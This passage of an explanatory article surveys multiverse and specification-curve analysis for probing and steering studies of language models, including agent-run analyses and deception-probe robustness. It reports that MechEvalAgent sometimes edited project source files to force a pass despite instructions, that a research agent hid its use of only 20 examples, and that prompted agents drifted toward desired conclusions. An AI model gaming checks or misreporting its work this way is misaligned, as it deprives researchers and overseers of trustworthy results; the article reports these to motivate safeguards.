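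Another test kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the later layers. Probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, but a comparison with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings.

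Each kind of comparison rules out a different explanation:

| Comparison | What researchers remove | What a better real result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and labels | Luck, including luck from searching many specifications |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the model learned | Information that an untrained network would pass on from the input |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything learned after the embeddings | Information already present in the vectors for individual tokens |
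| Random steering vectors of equal length | The vector's direction | Effects that a typical push of the same size would have |

*The Dead Salmons* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This works for a fixed direction, such as a steering vector, but not for a probe that researchers retrain on the rotated activations, because an ordinary penalised regression without rescaling can rotate its weights to match and will score exactly as before.

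If a probe's score doesn't beat the score from a random network, that undermines the claim that the model learned to represent the concept. The score is still valid, because the activations do contain the information, and that may be all someone building a detector needs. Even a probe that beats every comparison in the table may be detecting something correlated with the intended concept instead of the concept itself, depending on the contrast texts.

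### Flip rate and modal share

Researchers use the joint test to check whether chance could explain the curve. They may also want to know how much the conclusion depends on the specification. To measure this, they first use a rule fixed in advance to sort every result into one of a few conclusions, such as "raises the trait", "lowers the trait" or "no clear change".

The modal share is the share of specifications that lead to the most common conclusion, or max_c n_c / N, where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to conclusion c.

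The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

F is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, reach different conclusions. It is 0 when all specifications agree and 1 when no two do. With 24 specifications split evenly between two conclusions, F is 0.52.

Unlike the modal share, the flip rate F also depends on how the remaining specifications divide. If 15 of 24 specifications lead to one conclusion, the modal share is 0.625 regardless of the other nine. F is 0.49 if those nine all agree with each other and 0.62 if each reaches a different conclusion. F also depends on how finely researchers divide the conclusions, so flip rates aren't comparable between studies that use different rules for dividing them. A later section reports measured flip rates for circuits.

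Some flips come from noise. Estimates of 3.9 and 4.1 are practically the same but can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, which is a reason to publish the estimates alongside F.

To find which choice causes the disagreement, researchers hold one choice fixed at a time. For layer, they compute the flip rate among specifications that use layer 12, then among those that use layer 16, and so on, and average the results. If layer has little to do with the disagreement, the average will stay close to the overall flip rate. If the average falls sharply, many of the disagreements were between specifications that use different layers.

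### A worked example with 24 specifications

The following example is invented. Researchers claim that adding a formality vector at the middle layers of a 32-layer model makes its answers more formal. They declare four axes:

- Layer: 12, 16 or 20.
- Token position for extracting the vector: the end of the prompt, or the average over the answer.
- Judge: A or B, two language models that agree equally well with human ratings.
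- Coefficient rule: fixed at 1, or tuned to the highest value that keeps the answers coherent on separate questions.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. For each one, they measure the change in formality, on a scale from 0 to 100, from unsteered to steered answers to the same 200 questions. For simplicity, every estimate has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4 points, so a change above 4 counts as "raises", one below −4 as "lowers", and anything between as "unclear". The table shows the specification curve from the lowest estimate to the highest.

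| Rank | Change | Layer | Position | Judge | Coefficient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.1 | 20 | Prompt | B | Tuned | Lowers |
| 2 | −5.8 | 20 | Prompt | A | Tuned | Lowers |
| 3 | −4.9 | 20 | Answer | B | Tuned | Lowers |
| 4 | −3.2 | 20 | Answer | A | Tuned | Unclear |
| 5 | −1.9 | 20 | Prompt | B | Fixed | Unclear |
| 6 | −0.8 | 20 | Prompt | A | Fixed | Unclear |
| 7 | 0.6 | 20 | Answer | B | Fixed | Unclear |
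| 8 | 1.4 | 20 | Answer | A | Fixed | Unclear |
| 9 | 3.3 | 16 | Prompt | B | Fixed | Unclear |
| 10 | 4.6 | 16 | Prompt | A | Fixed | Raises |
| 11 | 5.9 | 16 | Answer | B | Fixed | Raises |
| 12 | 6.7 | 12 | Prompt | B | Fixed | Raises |
| 13 | 7.2 | 16 | Answer | A | Fixed | Raises |
| 14 | 7.9 | 12 | Prompt | A | Fixed | Raises |
| 15 | 8.4 | 16 | Prompt | B | Tuned | Raises |
| 16 | 9.1 | 12 | Answer | B | Fixed | Raises |
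| 17 | 9.8 | 16 | Prompt | A | Tuned | Raises |
| 18 | 10.6 | 12 | Answer | A | Fixed | Raises |
| 19 | 11.5 | 16 | Answer | B | Tuned | Raises |
| 20 | 12.2 | 12 | Prompt | B | Tuned | Raises |
| 21 | 13.1 | 16 | Answer | A | Tuned | Raises |
| 22 | 14.0 | 12 | Prompt | A | Tuned | Raises |
| 23 | 15.3 | 12 | Answer | B | Tuned | Raises |
| 24 | 17.4 | 12 | Answer | A | Tuned | Raises |

Steering raises formality in 15 specifications, has an unclear effect in six and lowers formality in three. The modal share is 15/24 = 0.625, and the flip rate is

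F = 1 − (15 × 14 + 6 × 5 + 3 × 2) / (24 × 23) = 1 − 246/552 = 0.554

Two randomly chosen specifications are therefore slightly more likely to disagree than to agree.

The median change is about 7 points. To test all 24 specifications jointly, the researchers can reuse the scores they already have. If steering does nothing, a question's score is as likely to go up as down. They therefore pick about half of the questions at random, reverse the sign of every change for those questions in all 24 specifications, and recompute the median. This test is approximate because all the specifications share the same unsteered answers. Suppose they repeat the procedure 999 times, and 4 of the rounds give a median at least as far from zero as the real one. The p-value is then (1 + 4)/(999 + 1) = .005. Chance is a poor explanation for the curve as a whole, but the test does not explain why the specifications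 disagree or show that the vector's direction matters. Testing whether direction matters would require steering with random vectors of the same length.

The table below gives the flip rates when each axis is held fixed in turn. The last column shows how often specifications that differ on only one axis lead to different conclusions.

| Axis | Flip rate at each level | Average | Conclusion changes when only this axis changes |
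|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0 (12), 0.25 (16), 0.54 (20) | 0.26 | 16 of 24 pairs |
| Token position | 0.62 (prompt), 0.53 (answer) | 0.58 | 2 of 12 pairs |
| Judge | 0.53 (A), 0.62 (B) | 0.58 | 2 of 12 pairs |
| Coefficient rule | 0.53 (fixed), 0.53 (tuned) | 0.53 | 4 of 12 pairs |

Fixing the layer cuts the flip rate by more than half, while fixing any other axis leaves it almost unchanged. The flip rate is still 0.54 at layer 20, where the coefficient rule matters most. All four specifications with a fixed coefficient give unclear results there, while three of the four with a tuned coefficient show a decrease in formality. This effect is hard to see in the averages for the coefficient rule because the rule changes the conclusion only once at the other two layers.

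The researchers could write: "Adding the vector at layers 12 and 16 made answers more formal in 15 of 16 specifications, and the effect was unclear in the other. At layer 20 it never made them more formal, and with a tuned coefficient it usually made them less formal." They could not keep their original claim about the middle layers, because layer 20 was one of the layers they had declared.

They might now claim only that steering works at layers 12 and 16. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they chose those layers after seeing the results, so they should test it on new questions. They also haven't tested layers 13 to 15.

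Rohrer and colleagues warn about an "illusion of probability", which here would mean reading the modal share of 0.625 as a 62.5% chance that the vector makes answers more formal. The share depends on which specifications the researchers include, even when the model and the vector stay the same. If they had also included layers 13 and 14, and all 16 of the new specifications had raised formality, the share would have been 31 out of 40, or 78%. If they had included layers 22 and 24 instead, and none of the new specifications had raised it, the share would have been 15 out of 40, or 38%. Even a nearly unanimous result can mislead. Almost 99% of the hurricane specifications had the predicted sign, but shuffled names produced agreement that strong often enough to give a p-value of .156.

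## Using AI agents to list and run the alternatives

Most of the human work in a multiverse analysis is listing the choices and writing code that runs every combination. AI agents, language models that can read files and write and run code, can now do both. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to run multiverse analyses of ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The crowdsourced study of semantic priming, which also surveyed experts, took about 15 months to cover one question.

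### How agents divide the work

In Gao and Xiao's system, each agent has one job and no agent checks its own work. One agent fixes the grid and the statistical test before any agent runs an alternative analysis, so none can drop an option because of its result. The table below lists the main roles, which Gao and Xiao used on business and economic data. The last column suggests what each agent might do in a probing study.

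| Role | Task | Possible task in a probing study |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | Recomputes the published result | Retrains the published probe and compares its AUROC |
| Lister | Lists the choices and their options, each tied to a variable or file | Lists layers, token positions, templates and probe types |
| Validator | Rates each option, then selects the grid and the test | Rejects splits that separate paired statements |
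| Programmer | Writes and runs one script for the whole grid | Trains a probe for every specification |
| Reviewer | Checks the script against the ratings and the data | Looks for leaks between training and test sets |

If the reviewer finds an error that makes the results untrustworthy, the programmer has to fix it before anyone reads the results. Across the ten papers, reviewers found five such errors and about 40 other major problems. One programming agent had labelled a shuffling procedure as a randomisation test, but the procedure was invalid and would still have produced a plausible p-value.

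Gao and Xiao chose this design after a pilot in which 150 agents independently tested the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as human analysts. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Many agents also repeated each other's analyses, so asking one agent for a full list of choices was more efficient.

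Written reviews from other agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Many agents switched methods after seeing the five top-rated reports, apparently by imitation, but this did not settle their disagreements either. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best analysis.

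A list from a single source can also miss options. All 150 agents in the pilot fitted the same general kind of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in the study the pilot imitated, though the wording of the instructions may have contributed. When a model from another company repeated the analysis of the ten papers, it reached the same overall verdict on six. On one of the other four, it never proposed a control that the first grid had included in every specification, and 46% of its specifications supported the published finding, compared with 10% in the first grid. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. Probing researchers might still need to add options themselves, because models trained on the same literature may share its gaps.

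### How published findings fared

The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, then ran 1,755 specifications. Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a finding if its estimate had the published sign and p < .05. The share of supporting specifications ranged from zero to 78%. The direction of the effect was usually more robust than its significance.

A high share of supporting specifications can still be misleading. For one paper, 91 of 192 specifications supported the finding, but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the treatment.

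*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) is a much larger study that applied a similar system to 324 finance and accounting papers. The papers reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as rule changes, that researchers can use to estimate causal effects. The agents listed a median of 26 choices and 215 options per paper. They then varied the four to eight choices they judged most important, in grids of 100 to 250 specifications, which produced 62,409 usable specifications in total.

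This time, a specification supported a claim if it had the published sign and p < .10. Across 304 claims of a positive or negative effect, an average of 25% of specifications supported the claim (median 15%), and an average of 68% had the published sign.

Differences in the data probably explain some of the low support. The agents had the authors' data for only eight papers and usually had to rebuild the data from other sources. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 41% of specifications supported the claims the agents reproduced, compared with 14% for the rest. A real effect can also lose significance in a noisier analysis, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the findings are false.

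Among the reproduced claims for which the agents could identify the original specification, that specification supported the finding in 81% of cases under the grid's own statistical test. Average support fell to 64% when one choice changed and to 47% when three or more did. Conventional robustness tables change one choice at a time, so they would have made these findings look more robust than the full grids did.

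The results could also depend on which alternatives the validator allowed. It rated 52% of all options valid, 27% questionable and 21% invalid. It excluded invalid options from the choices that varied but kept questionable ones, and 38% of the specifications, or about 23,700, used at least one questionable option. Leaving out those specifications lowered the average share of supporting specifications only from 24% to 23% in the same papers, so questionable options do not explain the low average. The shares with and without them also had a correlation of 0.97 across papers.

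However, this check relies on the validator's own ratings. Gao and Xiao ran each paper once with a single validator, so they do not know how much another validator's ratings would have changed the results. In 259 papers, the validator had excluded at least one option that the original authors used. Restoring those options raised the average share from 23% to 26%. After the last round of review, 108 serious problems were still unresolved, and 14 of them could affect estimates.

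### Why low cost cuts both ways

When analyses take little effort to run, a multiverse becomes practical for an ordinary paper. It also becomes easy to try many analyses and report only the one with the desired result.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how far instructions can steer agents towards a conclusion. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents ran on four language models with five sets of instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to search for a significant result. A separate agent read the full record of every run and approved 3,303 of 4,946. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most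 encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones. Excluding the runs that the reviewing agent rejected reduced this effect but did not remove it. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible, without encouraging a search, made only a modest difference.

Belief alone had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). In one experiment, agents told to hold either pro- or anti-immigration views tested whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The researchers told them to be rigorous and did not ask for any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then reported one. The gap between the two groups' results was close to zero in the first round, but it grew as the agents explored different analyses and grew again when they chose what to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between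 human teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to fit 100 models, which may be why belief mattered less in their study.

Reviewing only the final analysis does little to expose this kind of search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, an AI reviewer approved 137 of the 160 analyses that agents reported across four research questions, and approval rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs. In a sample of 40 analyses, 31 won approval from a majority of their human reviewers, although the reviewers often disagreed with each other. All these reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis. In Bertran and colleagues' study, the reviewing agent could see the whole search. It rejected more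 than half of the runs in which agents were told to seek confirmation, and between a fifth and a quarter of the others. The comparison is imperfect, because openly telling an agent to search probably leads to cruder mistakes, but it suggests that reviewers need to see the record of the search.

Miao and colleagues used such records to build a specification curve. They added agents with no stated view on immigration, collected about 6,000 specifications and kept the 4,392 that passed review. These differed in seven ways: the measure of immigration, the welfare outcome, the statistical method, the control variables, the treatment of differences between countries, the countries included and the survey years. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of specifications. The measure of immigration mattered most. Counting all immigrants living in a country tended to produce negative estimates, while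 counting new arrivals tended to produce positive ones.

The whole set cost about $100, or 1.6 cents per specification before review, which is cheap enough for routine use. But someone who wanted a positive estimate could also find one that passed review after three or four random draws, for less than ten cents. That estimate might not be statistically significant, but a longer search would also be cheap.

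Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses of the same data could have given:

m = 2 × min(share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 100 of the 4,392 results were at least as high as the reported one, m would be 200/4,392, or about 0.046. Among 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as consistent with selective reporting. The excess could also arise because people use methods that agents don't. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced. A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, but the analysis that produced it may be better than the common ones.

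### Agents in interpretability research

Agents have checked other people's experiments on how models work internally, and have also run their own. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that reads a study's report and runs its code. It uses yes-or-no checks to assess whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the results are reproducible, and whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task.

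Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their methods, evidence and claims fit together. Common problems included missing software packages, code that did not match the model's internal structure, missing significance tests and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. These rates are high partly because a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluation.

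Two of the failures are directly relevant to multiverse analysis. One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72. In another project, the public code for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the probe training code. Other researchers would have had to rewrite it before they could reproduce the probing results, let alone vary the analysis.

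MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and it reported 51 that they had not. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was assessed by only one of them, so these counts could change with independent reviewers. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter instructions, limits on file access and monitoring for changes. Researchers who use agents to run a multiverse would need similar safeguards, because an agent could alter a specification to make it work.

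Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present Mechanist, a system that proposes hypotheses about how models work and tests them using a library of 32 methods. To test how reliably it runs experiments, they had it reproduce 16 published papers, and human experts and the language model Claude Opus 5 judged the results. Mechanist was more reliable than the coding agent Claude Code and an earlier system for automated research. In one of its own studies, it switched off a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in the small model Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy on questions about what another person believed fell from 0.86 to 0.34.

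Neither system's evaluation was a multiverse analysis of a probing or steering claim. MechEvalAgent tests whether a finding generalises, but does not run a declared grid of alternative analyses. Mechanist comes closer, because one of its agents checks whether a supported conclusion holds with other methods, datasets or models. But if the conclusion fails, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the result holds or its revision budget runs out. Reporting only the final version would hide the failed attempts and make the conclusion look more robust than it is. Mechanist records its revisions, so researchers could report those attempts too.

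## Whether probing results survive other analyses

Several recent probing studies have rerun their analyses with other layers, tokens, wording or test data. Some of their conclusions barely changed, others weakened, and a few reversed.

### Sentiment directions in three languages

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested whether different samples of text give the same direction for sentiment. In each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message per pair. They split the topics in half at random, computed the mean-difference direction in each half, and took the cosine similarity of the two. The average over 100 random splits is the "split-half agreement", which is 1 if both halves always give the same direction.

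Their main claim is that agreement is highest in English, lower in Hausa and lowest in Yoruba. With final-token activations from four models, agreement ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 in English, 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa and 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. To check the claim, they repeated the analysis with 20 different splits of the topics, using both final-token activations and averages over all tokens.

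The order was the same in all 77 valid comparisons with the final token, but in only 56 of 65 with averaging. The 77 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 77 replications because they reuse the same topics and four models.

The criterion for a "valid" layer is also a choice. Said and colleagues rejected any layer where the sentiment direction was too similar to a direction for sentence length, which left 15 of 80 comparisons without a result when activations were averaged. Without this useful check, they would have chosen layer 2 for one model's averaged Yoruba activations, where agreement was high (0.943) but the sentiment and length directions were almost identical (cosine 0.997). But the cut-off of 0.15 was arbitrary, and trying three others changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 cases.

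Individual values varied much more than the order did. In the smallest model, agreement for Yoruba ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 across the divisions. In the main division, agreement was only 0.101, but a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, with a confidence interval above chance. A probe can therefore classify messages better than chance even when researchers could not expect to find the same direction again.

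### Medical questions in four styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, researchers trained probes on medical questions in textbook style to detect correct answers. They then tested the probes on held-out facts rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and colloquial posts. Their headline claim is that the truth direction is largely robust to writing style. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook questions, and how far it fell on the other styles depended on the rule for choosing a layer:

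| Rule for choosing the layer | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each model and style | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, best on average across the four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, best on textbook questions | 0.160 |

The first two rules use scores from the new styles to pick the layer. Only the third fits the situation of someone who has textbook questions and must apply the probe to whatever users write. The drop under the third rule is twice as large as under the second, which weakens the claim of robustness.

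The researchers also claim that a new style hurts the probes less than a new source of questions. Without retraining, the probes lost 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and 0.12 on MMLU-medical, another exam set. The researchers compare the style gap with the larger loss and conclude that the gap is smaller under all three rules. But they measured both losses at a layer chosen on textbook questions, so the closest comparison is the style gap of 0.160. The claim therefore holds for MedMCQA, where the loss is larger than that gap, but not for MMLU-medical, where the loss is smaller.

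Other choices had little effect on the style gap. It was 0.079 instead of 0.095 when a different language model rewrote the questions, and 0.075 when a mean difference replaced logistic regression. Removing rewrites that might have changed the medical facts moved the gap by at most 0.0023.

The drop in performance on MedMCQA also persisted when the format changed. Turning 100 of its short questions into longer case descriptions, with the answers unchanged, gave an AUROC of 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals. However, the AUROC rose to 0.727 when the language model that wrote the training questions rewrote both the questions and the answers. The probes may therefore rely partly on that model's phrasing, although the rewriting changed too many things at once to be sure.

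### A preregistered search for a capitulation direction

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether a direction in the activations predicts this, and whether it appears only in larger models. Their earlier study of two small models had found no usable direction. Before collecting new data, they published six hypotheses, the thresholds that results had to meet, and the order of the experiments.

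Aamir and Bin Adil put 568 trivia questions to eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each answer, the user objected by expressing simple doubt, citing an authority, expressing distress, or saying that other people disagreed. Each kind of objection had five wordings. They counted a "flip" when a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and a "hold" when it kept the correct answer. They excluded cases where the model withdrew its answer without giving another.

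For each question that produced both flips and holds, they computed the difference between the average activations of the two groups just before the model's second reply. They averaged these differences over questions to get a direction, and scored each question with a direction built from all the others.

A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also exceeded the mean plus two standard deviations of the AUROCs from 20 label shuffles. Labels were shuffled only within each question. In a positive control, the same method separated conversations with an objection from those without one, scoring 1.000 in all eight models. This shows that the method can find a direction when a strong one exists.

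| Model | AUROC at best layer | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate | Change in flip rate after removing the direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail | – |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail | −2.1 points (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen 3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail | – |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen 14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass | Not run |
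| Llama 1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail | – |
| Llama 3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail | – |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass | 1.4 points (−2.0 to 4.8) |

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate. If it had required only a result above the shuffled-label threshold, seven of the eight models would have passed, and there would have been no basis for the claim that the direction emerges with scale. The 0.70 threshold is a convention, but Aamir and Bin Adil fixed it in advance, so they could not have adjusted it to produce this pattern.

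They then removed the direction from the activations at every layer and asked held-out questions. In Qwen 7B, this lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a reduction of about a quarter. In Llama 8B, whose direction had only just passed the gate, removing it had no detectable effect, and the interval rules out a reduction as large as Qwen 7B's. In Qwen 1.5B, whose direction had failed the gate, removing it also had no clear effect.

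Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction passes predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are weak evidence for this. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so that model may not differ from Qwen 7B. The preregistration required a fourth test, on Qwen 14B, but they postponed it under a spending limit that they had also preregistered.

Two features of the design make the marginal pass look even weaker. First, the shuffled-label threshold for these directions doesn't correct for reporting the best of about 30 layers, so 0.710 may be slightly inflated. Second, each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection, and the direction could partly reflect the objection's wording. In a separate search of the models' attention heads, many heads in the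 first layer seemed to predict flips, although that layer has barely begun to process the text. Aamir and Bin Adil later built a direction within each kind of objection. These directions all pointed broadly the same way, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

Two of their claims about behaviour fared differently. They had predicted that, at every model size, objections would make models abandon correct answers more often than correct wrong ones. This prediction failed because the flip rate was 5.0 times the correction rate in Qwen 0.5B, but 0.7 times in Qwen 14B and 1.0 times in Llama 8B. Their earlier study had found that simple doubt unsettled Qwen models more than distress did, while Llama models showed the opposite pattern. When they used five wordings instead of one, this held in three of the four preregistered models. It disappeared in Llama 1B, where the original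 effect had been largest, so that result had probably depended on the particular wording.

### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil also describe five technical choices that can change a conclusion without appearing in the results table.

Numerical precision is the easiest choice to overlook. Models usually run with 16-bit numbers to save memory. When the researchers compared two 16-bit formats with 32-bit numbers, only 88.4% and 89.6% of the labels matched, so precision alone changed about one label in ten. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, so the flip rate may change much less. But an effect of 4.8 points is small enough for precision to matter, and the researchers ran the whole study at 32 bits.

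The second hazard is how researchers code the outcome. In Qwen 1.5B, distress alone caused a flip on 15 questions and simple doubt alone on 37, a ratio of 0.41. Counting withdrawn answers as flips raised the ratio to 1.47, which made distress appear more unsettling than doubt. The second result was not statistically significant, but a researcher who used only one coding would not have known that the direction of the effect depended on that choice.

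Third, the five wordings gave very different results. Models appeared to withdraw 0.9% of their answers under one wording and 25–30% under three others. Those three left out an explicit request to reconsider, and models often replied to the objection itself. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, models said that they had no friends. Such replies made up 50–99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

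The fourth hazard is the software used to alter activations, which made Llama 8B fall into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% when ordinary software ran the same model. The loops were equally common with and without the direction, so the comparison in the table is still fair, but its results come from a model that was behaving abnormally.

The last hazard is that a statistical threshold can work in one search and fail in another. For the attention heads, the researchers reused a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean shuffled score. Some heads had many extreme shuffled scores, which pushed their thresholds very high. The best head in Qwen 7B scored 0.840, below its own threshold of 0.924, yet the highest shuffled score among all 784 heads exceeded 0.821 in only 5% of shuffles. Setting the threshold directly from the distribution of these highest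 scores would have avoided the problem.

### Truth and deception probes on new data

Researchers often train deception probes by giving a model the same statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts with a probe of this kind from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had scored above 0.96 on tests such as deliberate underperformance. With the same instructions in Gemma 2 9B, the probe averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. These results considerably weaken the original claim of broad generalisation, although some of the difference may come from the model.

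To find out which choices mattered, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, tokens and layers. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

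The percentages are strikingly similar for the two models, but they depend on which options were tested. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new pairs of instructions, including some about behaviour that isn't deceptive, and tried only three layers in Gemma. A wider range of layers and a narrower range of instructions would probably have raised the percentage attributed to layer.

The best instructions also varied by dataset. On a test where models lie under pressure, the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while instructions about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Picking the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers picked those pairs using the test scores, which inflates the gain. When they used separate samples to choose one pair for all ten datasets, the average rose only to 0.721.

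Truth probes have similar trouble with new data. Ying and colleagues, whose probes missed sycophantic lies, also trained a probe on what they call expectation-inverted lies. It scored about 0.28 on five ordinary kinds of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. These results still support the claim that a single direction can separate truth from falsehood across these datasets, but they show that training on one dataset may not find it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes other cases where a probe fails in a new context although a linear probe could still recover the information.

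*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion. The researchers trained a truth probe on each of several tasks and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they take as evidence against a universal truth direction. But a cosine just below 0.5 is far from a right angle, and even probes trained on the same task can differ in direction. In the smallest model Said and colleagues studied, logistic regression probes trained on two halves of the English data had an average cosine of only 0.516. Without a same-task comparison like this, it's hard to tell how much of the difference between tasks is noise. The probes' failure to transfer between most tasks is better evidence against a universal direction, because it doesn't depend on how stable the probe weights are.

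Small changes of wording can also make probes perform worse. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that linear and non-linear truth probes both got worse as researchers reworded statements to look less like ordinary text, and the decline appeared across datasets and model families. The medical study found only a modest loss on colloquial questions, which also look very different from ordinary exam text, so unfamiliar wording doesn't always reduce performance by the same amount.

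Similar losses occur outside research on truth. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimate language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the average score fell from 0.587 on essays from the collections used in training to 0.379 on essays from new collections. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned to recognise languages and essay topics instead of proficiency.

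How researchers score tokens and fit the probe can matter too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested truth probes in 16 models. Most of the probes did worse when scoring every token instead of only the last, though one multiclass method stayed consistent. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), one implementation of a linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 across datasets, while an earlier logistic regression method reached 0.944. Both are linear, so a reader could not tell from the term "linear probe" alone which result to expect. By contrast, changing how a more complex probe combined its scores across tokens moved the median only from 0.975 to 0.969.

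### Control tasks and information in the text

The idea that a probe's score needs a comparison predates these studies. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels, so a high score means the probe itself is powerful enough to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that score much higher on the real task than on the control task.

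Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds two other reference points. The floor is the best score possible from simple information in the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. Garg then calculates how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity that the models needed to calculate. On a new distribution of data, the proportion of variance explained by the probe fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The score fell because the new data contained less information about the answer, not because the model's representation got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the probe's score was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01)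 = 0.78 before and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after.

Garg also revisited four well-known claims that language models represent where places are, where the pieces are in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and the user's demographic traits. Some of the claims held when compared with a baseline computed from the input text, but the text largely explained others. A multiverse that varied only layers and penalties could have failed to show this difference.

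### A result that stayed stable

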